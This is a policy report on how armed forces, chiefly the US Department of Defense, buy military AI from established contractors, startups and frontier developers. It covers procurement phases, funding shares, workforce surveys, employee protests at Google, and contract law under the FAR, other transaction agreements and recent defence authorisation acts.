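# Buying Military AI from Startups and from Established Defence Contractors

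## Who supplies military AI and how an ordinary purchase works

Military procurement is how armed forces acquire the goods and services they need. Along with ships, aircraft and ammunition, they now acquire artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks out vehicles in drone video, combines data from many sensors, helps staff plan an operation, or steers a drone after its radio link has failed. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the term "military AI capability" only for operational uses like these. It excludes AI for logistics, health services and personnel management because most of it does not raise the same concerns under international law.

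Armed forces buy military AI from very different kinds of companies. Most of the public evidence on how they buy it comes from the United States and its Department of Defense (DoD), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

### The suppliers

Established contractors are companies whose main business is selling to armed forces under standard defence contracts. People in the trade call the largest ones primes. Lockheed Martin, the world's largest, had arms revenues of $68.3 billion in 2025 (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing and Military Services Companies, 2025*). These companies often develop weapons at the government's expense. Under a "cost-plus" contract, the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Keeping Score on Procurement Reform* puts US spending on such contracts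 at $146 billion in fiscal 2025, about 30 percent of contract dollars.

Defence startups, by contrast, develop a military product with their own money and then try to sell it. They are young companies, usually funded by venture capital. The best-known is Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Its arms revenues grew by 115 percent in 2025, to $2.0 billion. Startups appeal to governments because private investors bear much of the early cost and risk, according to the Hoover Institution's *Venture Capital and National Security*.

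Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell them mainly to businesses and the public. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI, Google and several other firms signed agreements to make their AI available on the DoD's classified networks, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026).

Companies that supply military AI no longer divide neatly into startups and primes, although public argument tends to treat them that way. Palantir, a data-analysis firm founded in 2003, still campaigns against the old way of buying weapons. Yet its shares have traded publicly since 2020, it ranks 93rd among the world's arms companies, and the DoD now gives long-term funding to its battlefield software, which raises the problem of dependence on a single supplier. SpaceX rose from 53rd to 28th among DoD contractors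 in fiscal 2024, according to Forecast International's *Top 100 DoD Contractors 2024 and Top 10 FY26 Programs*. Washington Technology's *2026 Top 100* (2026) lists xAI, which develops frontier models, among SpaceX's lines of business, so SpaceX is both a large military contractor and an AI laboratory. US law divides companies differently, defining a "non-traditional defence contractor" as a firm that has not recently done DoD work under the government's full cost-accounting rules, and a very large company can qualify.

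Militaries seldom buy AI as a standalone product. Goussac and Boulanin describe it as an enabling technology, meaning that a single weapon may contain separate AI components for navigation, for combining sensor data and for predicting when parts will wear out. The company that signs the contract may therefore have trained none of the models inside. Project Maven, the DoD's first large attempt to apply AI to intelligence, has drawn on several companies. Google worked on it until thousands of its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon's cloud business and the frontier developer Anthropic then continued the work, and Palantir's Maven Smart System became the platform that soldiers use. ABC News' *Global arms industry revenues reach record high, with military AI companies growing* (2026) reports that US forces used it to identify targets in the strikes on Iran that began in February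 2026.

The primes also invest in startups. Axios reported in *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026) that Lockheed Martin's venture arm has invested in 14 of the 100 companies on a prominent list of privately funded defence firms. The newsletter Defense Tech and Acquisition found that federal data show little of what the primes buy from their subcontractors, so it is hard to tell how much startup technology ends up in the primes' own products.

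### How the money divides

Established contractors receive far more money than new firms by every available count, but the size of the gap depends on which contracts are counted. Between 2020 and 2024, private firms received $2.4 trillion in DoD contracts. Hartung and Semler calculate in *Profits of War* that $771 billion of this, about a third, went to Lockheed Martin, RTX, Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The $2.4 trillion includes everything the DoD buys from companies, including those outside the arms business.

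The split is much starker when only contracts to defence firms are counted. Using data from the analytics firm Govini, Jeans, Stone and Brock reported for Reuters that the primes held 92 percent of these contracts in the first three quarters of 2025, European companies 6.6 percent and startups 1.3 percent. The startups' share had doubled from 0.6 percent a year earlier.

The third common measure follows the list in which Lockheed Martin's venture arm is so active, the NatSec100. The Silicon Valley Defense Group, which advocates for the sector, compiles it each year from US national security companies with venture or private-equity backing. Federal obligations to these firms, meaning money the government has legally committed to them, rose 22 percent to $4.3 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY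 ‘25* (2026). Axios quotes an estimate that the same companies received 0.5 percent of DoD contract obligations. (The $4.3 billion covers all federal agencies, so dividing it by the DoD's total would give a misleading share.)

Lists like this are biased because they track privately held companies, so a firm that succeeds and goes public drops out, as a dozen earlier members have. Palantir is absent for the same reason. SpaceX alone can also change the result substantially. For 2024, the group reported nearly $2 billion in DoD spending on its list with SpaceX excluded, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Spending On Startups Doubles But Remains Scant Overall, SVDG Report Says*. Even when the successful firms are included, a large gap with established contractors remains. Anduril and Palantir together earned about a twentieth of what Lockheed Martin did in 2025, as measured by SIPRI's arms revenues,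 which cover sales of military goods and services to military customers.

None of these figures isolates AI. The closest comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which counted nine notable AI firms for whose work the DoD had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year, out of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Share of spending is also a poor guide to share of the AI, because hardware costs so much more. Defense Tech and Acquisition's *Headlines* compares two contracts, $77 billion for submarines and $54 billion for missile interceptors, with the $16 billion in federal obligations that the NatSec100 companies have ever received. Investors have put $118.2 billion into those companies, so most of them are still waiting for the orders that would justify the investment.

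### The six phases of a purchase

The ordinary way of buying weapons is slow partly by design. According to an essay by Modigliani and MacGregor, summarised in a Naval Postgraduate School newsletter (2026), the US system was designed to prevent a repeat of earlier cost overruns and contractor failures. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical purchase into six phases, each of which gives officials a chance to catch a particular kind of mistake.

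An ordinary purchase begins with the *need*. The army establishes what its units cannot currently do. For example, its analysts may be unable to keep up with the footage. As a safeguard, somebody has to justify the purchase. Officials should ask why the task calls for AI, whether more analysts or better cameras would do, and whether the army could use the software within its legal obligations and resources. Early conversations with suppliers can help answer these questions, but Goussac and Boulanin also see a danger that industry will end up shaping the requirement.

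During *specification*, the buyer turns the need into requirements that testers can check and the buyer can enforce under the contract. For the video software, these might include a maximum error rate, a confidence level below which the program must refer an image to a person, the records the supplier must keep, and the trials the software must pass. If nobody writes down how often the software may mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle, the army will struggle to add such a limit later.

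In the *search for suppliers* the army surveys the market and invites bids. Competition is a safeguard at this stage, because officials can compare rival offers and an open invitation makes favouritism harder. The UN Convention against Corruption obliges its parties to base public procurement on transparency, competition and objective criteria. Practice falls well short of this. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) identified 7,294 companies that each received at least 90 percent of their unclassified Army, Navy or Air Force money without competition in fiscal 2025. Together they received $97 billion, nearly a quarter of the three services' contract obligations. This practice, rather than the textbook version, is the right baseline for comparing startup deals with "normal" procurement.

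During *selection*, the buyer evaluates the bids, negotiates and chooses a winner. The most important requirement is that the buyer can test a supplier's claims independently, with its own experts or with outside evaluators it trusts. In the example, the army would run each program on footage that no bidder had seen. Under standard US rules, a rejected bidder can protest and make the agency defend its decision. If the software will be part of a weapon, government lawyers must also establish that the armed forces can use it lawfully. They do best to start this weapons review well before selection.

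*Contract and delivery management* settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, which documents it must hand over, and who is responsible for which failures. In the United States, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government contracts, provides default clauses, audit rights and dispute procedures, so officials don't have to negotiate each one. An other transaction agreement, a lighter form of contract outside the FAR, leaves most of these terms to negotiation. The usual clauses may not be enough for AI. In 2022, a DoD plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when a system cannot be used in line with the department's ethical principles.

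The last phase is *review*. The army compares what it received with what it asked for and with what its units turned out to need, so that it can learn from any failure before the next purchase. AI systems need repeated review. The principles that governments have adopted for military AI generally call for testing throughout a system's life and for a way to switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways.

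### Why AI strains the sequence

Practice varies between countries, and the phases of a software purchase already tend to overlap and repeat. Even so, Goussac and Boulanin give three reasons why AI fits the process badly.

Ordinary military purchasing can be too slow for AI. The US Air Force's F-35 programme took shape in the mid-1990s, and the first aircraft arrived in 2011. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that product timelines in their field run to weeks or months. Both companies stand to gain from faster purchasing, so their word alone is not enough, but the war in Ukraine also suggests that speed matters, because an advantage from new AI can disappear within months as the enemy finds a countermeasure. Even the reformed procurement model that Britain adopted in 2024 looks slow by comparison, since it allows up to three years for a digital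 programme and five for equipment. Cutting formal decision points would save time, but it would also remove chances to question or stop a purchase.

The ordinary purchasing process is also linear. It assumes that requirements stay fixed while engineers design, build and deliver a finished product. But AI developers train a model, test it, and retrain it when new data come in. If the enemy starts to camouflage its vehicles differently, the supplier of the video software will want to update the model, and the version in use in October may no longer be the one that passed the trials in May. To deal with this problem in software, Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" method of repeated small cycles in the 1980s, and the British defence ministry now treats spiral development as its default. Some suppliers offer AI as a service and update it continuously through the cloud, so the buyer has no fixed product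 to accept or reject.

The remaining reason is that the behaviour of AI is hard to verify. Traditional acceptance tests rely on equipment responding the same way under the same conditions, so that engineers can measure and replicate its performance. This contrast with AI is slightly simplified, since modern aircraft also carry a lot of ordinary software. Testers largely cannot use formal verification, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, on machine-learning systems. They therefore depend on simulations and field trials, which cover only some of the situations a war will produce. When the software mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, its developers may be unable to find out why. The purchasing agency can wait until the system meets established safety standards, which may take a very long time, or look for new measures of what counts as safe enough.

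Shorter timetables and repeated updates would reduce the mismatch of pace, but they would not make a model's behaviour easier to verify, and they would leave testers less time with each version. The US government nonetheless favours speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that the DoD will accept more bad purchases if its forces get useful technology sooner. How much of the scrutiny in the six phases, if any, must a government give up to reach the people who build the best AI?

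## Establishing who has the AI expertise and whether they will work for the military

Many military uses of AI do not need the people who build the best AI. An army that first works out which skills a task requires can often choose from more suppliers. It then has less reason to relax its usual scrutiny to attract any one of them.

### Which experts a task needs

Frontier AI researchers design and train the largest general-purpose models. Machine-learning engineers adapt existing methods to a particular job, for example by training a vision model on labelled drone footage. Defence integration specialists make AI software work with a military's sensors, radios, aircraft and classified networks.

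The buyer can usually tell from the task whom it needs. If analysts want to question thousands of written reports in plain language, a frontier model will probably do better than anything the army could commission for itself, though the army may need only access to the model and none of its developers' time. Spotting vehicles in video is a much narrower task, which ordinary machine-learning engineers can handle if the army has footage to train and test the software on. If the hard part is running the software on a small drone with no radio link, or connecting it to a weapon's controls, integration specialists matter most. A researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind told Fortune magazine that current language models are too slow and too large to embed in something like a drone (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

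Many systems need several kinds of expert, and a supplier may offer only some of them. An executive at a large technology firm told Andrew Bowne, a DoD lawyer, that the firm would gladly supply computer vision and rugged hardware, but that the military would have to train the model for its own purpose and put it on a drone. Bowne (2023) reports this in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, his doctoral thesis on why AI companies do or do not sell to the DoD. A buyer who overlooks the work left to the military will find after awarding the contract that nobody has agreed to do it.

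These specialists also work in different places. Most frontier researchers work for a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Machine-learning engineers are spread across many more companies. Bowne searched business databases for US firms whose AI products might have a military use, found 370, and thought the true number was probably higher. Integration specialists work mainly at the primes and at newer military suppliers such as Palantir and Anduril. AI professionals also cluster geographically. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, sampled about 4,000 of them in the six US metropolitan areas with the most AI-skilled workers. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports that 39 percent of the sample worked in San Francisco and only 9 percent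 in Washington.

Choosing between these groups takes some expertise. Several executives whom Bowne interviewed thought that senior DoD officials often lacked it, and that some contracts therefore went to the firms with the best marketing. Some of these executives had lost bids, which gave them a motive to think so. Still, an official who cannot tell a hard AI problem from an easy one is likely to overpay for a famous laboratory or underestimate the work of integration.

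### Four ways to bring the expertise in

A military can buy a finished product, pay a firm's engineers to work on its problem, hire experts as its own staff, or commission them as part-time officers. Buyers tend to compare these options on speed and price. The options also differ in what the military keeps when the arrangement ends.

Buying a finished product is usually the quickest option. When the licence runs out, the army loses the software but keeps its own data and whatever its users have learned, though it will have learned little about how the model works. A director at a large corporation told Bowne that an ordinary software licence may suit AI once developers no longer have to build it from scratch for each use. There may be no finished product to license for a new military task.

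Engaging a firm's engineers makes more sense in that case. They can watch the analysts at work, train a model on military data and revise it as errors appear. All 111 firms in Bowne's survey rated contact with the end user during the contract as at least somewhat important, but it can be hard to get. One chief executive said that the DoD met the company only monthly, which slowed a development method that depends on frequent feedback. The military may keep the trained model, code, labelled data and documentation afterwards, but only if the contract gives it those rights. Suppliers resist giving up these rights, and 83 percent of the firms called the ability to negotiate intellectual property extremely or very important. The engineers also take with them much of what they know about why the model fails. If only they can update it, the military will depend on their employer.

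Hiring keeps AI expertise inside the government for as long as the employee stays. An employee can also test several suppliers' claims, so hiring is useful even to an army that buys all its AI systems. But it is difficult to compete with private employers for these people. Bowne's interviewees listed recruitment and talent management among the DoD's internal problems, and Aiken and colleagues note that the department cannot match the resources of private AI developers. A ministry could realistically hire enough engineers to judge and adapt AI systems, but hiring enough researchers to train its own frontier model would be far harder.

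The US Army has also tried commissioning technologists as reservists. In June 2025 it swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, where they would be part-time senior advisers on targeted projects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They included Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and Kevin Weil, then an executive at OpenAI. They did not have to leave their jobs, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Unveils Executive Innovation Corps, Taps Private Sector Tech Leaders as Advisers*. The Army commissioned three more executives in June 2026, after cutting about a year from its process for commissioning civilians directly, according to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). The Navy plans to do the same, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more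 tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

Detachment 201 gives the Army advice and contacts, but seven part-time executives cannot do the work of a software team, such as training models. The detachment also leaves behind no code or data, though its reservists can return for another project, which a contractor's engineer who has left usually will not do without a new contract. It also creates a conflict of interest. Palantir sells software to the Army, so an officer who advises on the Army's technology while working for Palantir has a stake in the advice. Goussac and Boulanin's worry about industry shaping military requirements is especially relevant here. The Army can reduce the problem by keeping these officers away from decisions that affect their employers, but the executives who know most about military AI often work for the companies with the most to sell to the Army.

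### Whether companies will sell

Bowne invited 370 firms to take part in the survey. Of these, 153 agreed and 111 completed it, each through someone who knew how the company made business decisions. The sample included 49 early-stage startups, 51 firms with later-stage funding and 11 public companies. About 84 percent would have counted as small businesses for a DoD contract. Bowne then interviewed 15 respondents, chosen to cover a wide range of company sizes, locations and experience with the military.

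The firms liked the DoD as a customer much more than they liked how it buys. The table combines the three levels of agreement on the survey's seven-point scale, and does the same for the three levels of disagreement. The figures are percentages, and some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Statement put to the firms | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DoD is an attractive customer | 91 | 4 | 5 |
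| We trust the DoD to use AI ethically | 76 | 15 | 8 |
| We are comfortable that the DoD may use our product for lethal purposes | 65 | 25 | 11 |
| A DoD contract would harm our image | 9 | 14 | 77 |
| Barriers to entering the defence market are low and easily overcome | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| Competing for a DoD contract is harder and slower than for a commercial one | 88 | 8 | 4 |
| Performing a DoD contract costs more than a commercial one | 79 | 16 | 5 |

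The interviews help to explain this combination. Revenue was the only attraction that all 15 executives discussed, although many also mentioned national security and the chance to work on hard problems. Some valued a DoD contract mainly as an advertisement. One chief executive would accept very low margins on DoD work because commercial customers pay more for technology they think the military finds useful.

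The executives complained mostly about delays, costs and how hard the military was to navigate. One firm had submitted a proposal about two years earlier and was still waiting for a decision. Startups said they would run out of money if they had to wait more than six months for a contract. Many firms refused to bid on anything that required them to follow the government's cost-accounting standards. A new entrant from Austin needed a consultant from a venture fund to work out whom in the Air Force to approach, and attributed its eventual success to luck.

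Ethics mattered less to their decisions. No interviewee called military use an absolute deal-breaker. Several distinguished general-purpose technology from products made specifically for combat, and one compared this to the difference between building cars and building tanks. Most interviewees would supply AI for lethal use if a human stayed in control, but some startups would not. For a number of firms the worry was commercial, since they expected to lose civilian customers if the public associated them with killing.

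Bowne concludes that ethical concerns are unlikely to limit the DoD's access to commercial AI much. The evidence supports this for small companies already interested in military work, but it is much weaker for other companies. Participants volunteered and knew the researcher worked for the DoD. More than three-quarters of the firms had already performed a DoD contract, and a quarter earned at least 70 percent of their revenue from DoD contracts. Companies that find military work objectionable had little reason to spend time on a 73-question survey about it. The interviews are also old for this field. Bowne was already describing them in print in February 2021, years before frontier developers put their models on classified networks.

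The answers about barriers are harder to dismiss, because a sample tilted towards firms that want DoD business should, if anything, understate how many companies the process puts off. Two of the 15 interviewees said their firms had given up on DoD opportunities altogether to avoid hiring specialists in DoD contracts.

### Whether engineers will do the work

A chief executive who wants to sell AI to the military needs employees who are willing to build it. Between March and May 2020, CSET emailed a survey to its sample of roughly 4,000 AI professionals and received 160 responses. Among those who answered the main question, 38 percent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the DoD, nearly 40 percent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

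In an experiment by Aiken and colleagues, respondents considered a hypothetical DoD project for humanitarian relief, back-office administration or the battlefield, and were most willing to work on humanitarian relief. Restricting the funding to basic research also raised their willingness. The most common reasons for refusing were discomfort with how the DoD would use the technology and fear of causing harm. Respondents whose employers had held DoD contracts were more positive than the rest. Familiarity may reduce suspicion, or people who object to military work may avoid such employers.

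RAND, a US research organisation with close ties to the defence establishment, ran a larger survey in 2021, with 1,178 responses from software engineers who worked at major Silicon Valley companies or defence contractors, or who had graduated from leading computer science departments. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, reports that most respondents were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses. Protective uses, such as intercepting an enemy's drones, had overwhelming support, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision. RAND asked whether engineers were comfortable with a use of AI, while CSET asked whether they would work on it themselves, which some might decline to do even if they accept that the army should have it.

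Both surveys had very low response rates, 4 percent for CSET and about 1 percent for RAND, so their exact percentages deserve little weight. Aiken and colleagues call their own results only a first step. Both surveys also predate the war in Ukraine and today's AI models. They still show that engineers held a wide range of views in 2020 and 2021, and that the label "military AI" was too broad to predict whether a given engineer would object. A buyer who needs people for missile defence or logistics should expect less resistance than one who needs people for an autonomous weapon.

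### What the protests at Google changed

The best-known refusal is the 2018 protest by Google employees over the company's 18-month contract for Project Maven. They wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and several resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

Maven continued with other suppliers, but the protest did affect what Google's engineers worked on, because the company became wary of defence projects for several years. Protest achieved less at Microsoft, where employees objected in 2018 to a bid for a large DoD cloud-computing contract. The company went ahead with the bid and won the contract the following year.

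Google dropped its public pledge on weapons in February 2025. A year later its employees protested again, this time with OpenAI staff. Anthropic was resisting DoD demands over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided" urged Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands. More than 200 employees of the two companies had signed by 27 February, according to Axios's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) later reported nearly 900. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

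Another letter came on 27 April, while Google was negotiating to put its Gemini models on classified military networks. More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them as writing that, as people who work on AI, they knew that "these systems can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". Google signed the deal within days and told its staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

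The people who spoke to Nolan gave several reasons why a tactic that had worked in 2018 failed in 2026. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position, and some companies hoped that AI would replace engineers anyway. After Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Many employees did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Refusing was also risky, since the DoD had told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

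What the DoD was buying also differed. For Maven, it needed Google's engineers to develop software for a military task, so engineers who refused were withholding labour from that task. For the 2026 contract, it mainly wanted access to an existing model. Anyone who improves Gemini for the public also improves it for the military, whether or not they agree to. Google would still need some staff for the contract itself, because it agreed to adjust the model's safety filters at the government's request, but it could probably fill those few posts with volunteers.

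Some employees have left instead. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes the two months that Alex Turner, a research scientist, spent trying to prevent the deal before leaving. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director also left over the military contracts. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in protest at Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid. Such resignations deprive Google of skilled people, but they do not take anyone off a military project.

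In May, DeepMind's British staff turned to a more durable form of pressure, a campaign for union recognition, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). On 12 November two unions asked a government arbitration body to trigger a ballot, according to a WIRED report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). By 1 December a vote covering about 1,200 London employees was approaching, and the organisers wanted a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). Such a right would be easy to apply to a bespoke project like Maven, but with a general-purpose model it is much less clear which work an objector could refuse.

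Employee protest has therefore changed the supplier once, in 2018, and for some years it also changed what one company's engineers worked on. The 2026 letters had neither effect at Google. Employees' views matter most to the buyer when it contracts for the work of a firm's engineers and least when it licenses a finished model. They still matter in the second case, because a military that depends on a frontier developer also depends on that company keeping its best researchers.

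### Whether startups offer better people than the primes

Supporters of buying from startups often argue that the best AI engineers work at startups and would never join a prime. The most direct test would compare what startups and primes pay for the same job, whom each hires, and where their employees go when they leave. The surveys offer only indirect evidence. Bowne chose not to compare traditional contractors with other firms, or startups with public companies, because the groups were too small.

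The thesis contains one useful remark on pay, from an executive at a traditional defence contractor, who said that many employees could earn more in the commercial sector but stayed for the problems and the mission. This fits the claim that contractors are at a disadvantage in hiring, but it also shows that they can keep people who could earn more elsewhere. It does not show that defence startups pay more than primes. Startups can offer shares that may become valuable, but they too have to compete with large technology companies for engineers.

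The evidence on willingness does not favour startups either. Aiken and colleagues found no significant difference between employees of large and small companies in their attitude to DoD-funded work. The executives who ruled out lethal uses even under human control came from startups. Established contractors also have the more relevant experience, at least for some tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, almost 20 percent of the defence-industry software engineers in RAND's survey had served in the US armed forces, compared with less than 2 percent of those in Silicon Valley. Military service helps an engineer understand how soldiers will use a system, which matters a good deal in integration, though it does not make anyone better at machine learning.

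Formal bidding may hide what new firms can do. One newcomer told Bowne it had beaten a major prime contractor after the agency gave the competitors a synthetic dataset and watched their software work on it. The firm believed it would never have won on a written proposal, and entered only because it knew there would be a demonstration. This is a single case, told by the winner, but it suggests an advantage in judging people by their working software, whichever kind of company employs them.

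For frontier research, the choice between startups and primes matters little, since few companies of either kind train frontier models. Both can build on models from OpenAI, Google or another developer, so the buyer may reach the same researchers' work through either. A prime can also bring in a startup's engineers as subcontractors or buy the company. The evidence supports less than is usually claimed, only that commercial firms employ many capable AI engineers and that the DoD's purchasing process discourages some of those firms from bidding. The buyer has to check in each bid whether a startup has better people for the job, by asking which engineers will do the work, how much of their time the military will get, and what happens if they leave.

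## Choosing the legal form of the purchase

After finding a company with the right engineers, a US buyer has to decide what kind of agreement to sign. A standard FAR contract comes with default protections, but an other transaction agreement starts from a "blank sheet of paper", according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Officials using one have to ask for each protection and may have to give something up to get it.

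### Four kinds of agreement

A standard FAR contract suits a product that the military buys to its own specifications. Any responsible company can bid, and officials normally judge the bids against published criteria. Many of the clauses are meant to stop the government from overpaying. Depending on the size and type of contract, the company may have to disclose its costs, follow the government's accounting standards and open its books to DoD auditors. The government can also end the contract whenever it chooses, while the company generally cannot.

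Part 12 of the FAR covers commercial products and services, which are broadly those that companies also sell or offer to civilian customers. The buyer pays a market price without examining the seller's costs, and usually accepts the seller's standard software licence. This form suits a subscription to a general-purpose language model but is a poor fit for software that only finds targets, although a supplier may present such software as a small modification of something it sells to civilians.

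Congress first allowed other transaction agreements in 1989, for research at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, and later extended them to the whole DoD and to prototypes and production. Section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code covers research. Section 4022, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, covers prototypes, which include any "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". An army that pays a firm to adapt a commercial vision model to drone footage can therefore call the result a prototype, but it cannot so easily use the section to order more copies of a finished product. MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026) points out that executive orders now call for these agreements whatever the type of project, while the statutes still require research or a prototype.

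Established contractors can use section 4022 too. A prototype agreement has to meet only one of four conditions:

- At least one non-traditional contractor or non-profit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
- All the significant participants are small businesses or non-traditional contractors.
- Parties other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

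A prime can therefore lead the project if it brings in one non-traditional partner for an important component.

The DoD can also use section 4025 to pay a prize for a demonstrated technical result. The contest rules then take the place of a contract, at least until the DoD places an order with the winner.

| | FAR contract | FAR Part 12 purchase | Prototype agreement (section 4022) | Prize (section 4025) |
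|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Any responsible company | Sellers of commercial products and services | Any company, if the project meets one of the four conditions | Whoever the contest rules admit |
| How award works | Open competition, with exceptions | Open competition, often with simpler procedures | Competition "to the maximum extent practicable" | Judges compare results |
| Limits and approvals | No general ceiling; senior approval for large awards without competition | As for a FAR contract | Written approval above $100 million; above $500 million, higher approval and 30 days' notice to Congress | Senior approval for large prizes |
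| Audit | Standard clauses | Limited | GAO access above $5 million, with exceptions; the rest negotiable | Little, since the DoD pays for a result |
| Cost data | Required above a threshold, with exceptions | Normally none | Negotiable | None |
| Intellectual property | Depends mainly on who paid for development | The seller's usual licence | Negotiable | Depends on the contest rules |
| Disputes during the work | Statutory procedure with a right of appeal | As for a FAR contract | Negotiable | Depends on the contest rules |

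The forms also differ in how a losing bidder can challenge the award. After a FAR competition, it can protest to GAO or to the US Court of Federal Claims. Congress has never created an equivalent procedure for other transaction agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). GAO will generally consider only whether the agency should have used an ordinary contract instead, though in 2024 it also took jurisdiction over a multi-phase award that in effect decided who could compete for a later contract. The Court of Federal Claims hears cases connected with a procurement, and held in 2024 that one agreement qualified because it anticipated a production contract. Remaining cases may go to the federal district courts, so a losing startup may first have to litigate which forum can hear its complaint.

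### Changes to the law since 2025

Ordinary contracts have become less burdensome. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, raised the threshold for certified cost or pricing data from about $2.5 million to $10 million for contracts signed after June 2026. A company must vouch for such data when, for example, the DoD expects only one offer. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes this and several related changes. The act told officials to raise the threshold for full coverage by the cost-accounting standards from $50 million to $100 million. It also let contracting officers make awards of up to $100 million without competition and without a senior official's approval, up from $10 million.

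Non-traditional contractors gained the most. Section 1826 of the act exempts what they sell to the DoD from the rules on certified cost data, allowable costs and accounting systems, even under a FAR contract, unless the head of the contracting office waives the exemption in writing. This removes much of one classic argument for other transaction agreements, because under either form a non-traditional firm can now avoid most of the cost accounting that put off many of the firms Bowne studied.

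The exemption also means that a FAR contract gives the buyer less insight into a startup's costs than is commonly assumed. Briefing Papers raises the question, which the act leaves open, of what standard auditors will apply if the government reimburses such a firm's costs. The exemption helps large firms too. Microsoft counts as non-traditional, and the higher threshold should let more companies qualify, because the legal definition depends on full coverage by the accounting standards.

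Two other changes favour commercial AI. Before the DoD buys a non-commercial product, officials must now determine from market research that no commercial product would meet the need. The act also authorises the DoD to buy services billed by use, which is how many AI companies charge. If the DoD adds features worth up to a quarter of such a contract's original value, the law treats the addition as competitive. This suits software that changes every few weeks, but a supplier could add target ranking to a service that only labelled vehicles, without rivals having the chance to offer a better version.

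The council that maintains the FAR is rewriting it. In 2025 it issued model "class deviations", which let agencies depart from the published text before formal rulemaking. In June 2026 it proposed the first four of 12 planned rules, covering 20 parts of the FAR, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The White House budget office expected two more packages to cover the rest, and the proposals include a full review of the rules at least every four years (OMB (2026)). Until the rewrite is finished, a contracting officer has to check which version of a clause the agency is using.

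Section 4022 has been steadier. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the section updated in September 2026, lists only a spelling correction from the 2026 act. That may change with the defence bill for fiscal 2027. A House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, had a section amending other transaction authority. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December, includes a pilot programme of prizes for military acquisition requirements.

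*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains that the summer versions of the bill from both chambers also addressed intellectual property, making "government purpose rights" the default in their right-to-repair provisions. Under these rights, the government can generally let another contractor use a supplier's technical data for government work but not for commercial sales. Congress had dropped a similar measure a year earlier after manufacturers objected.

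### How a prototype becomes a production order

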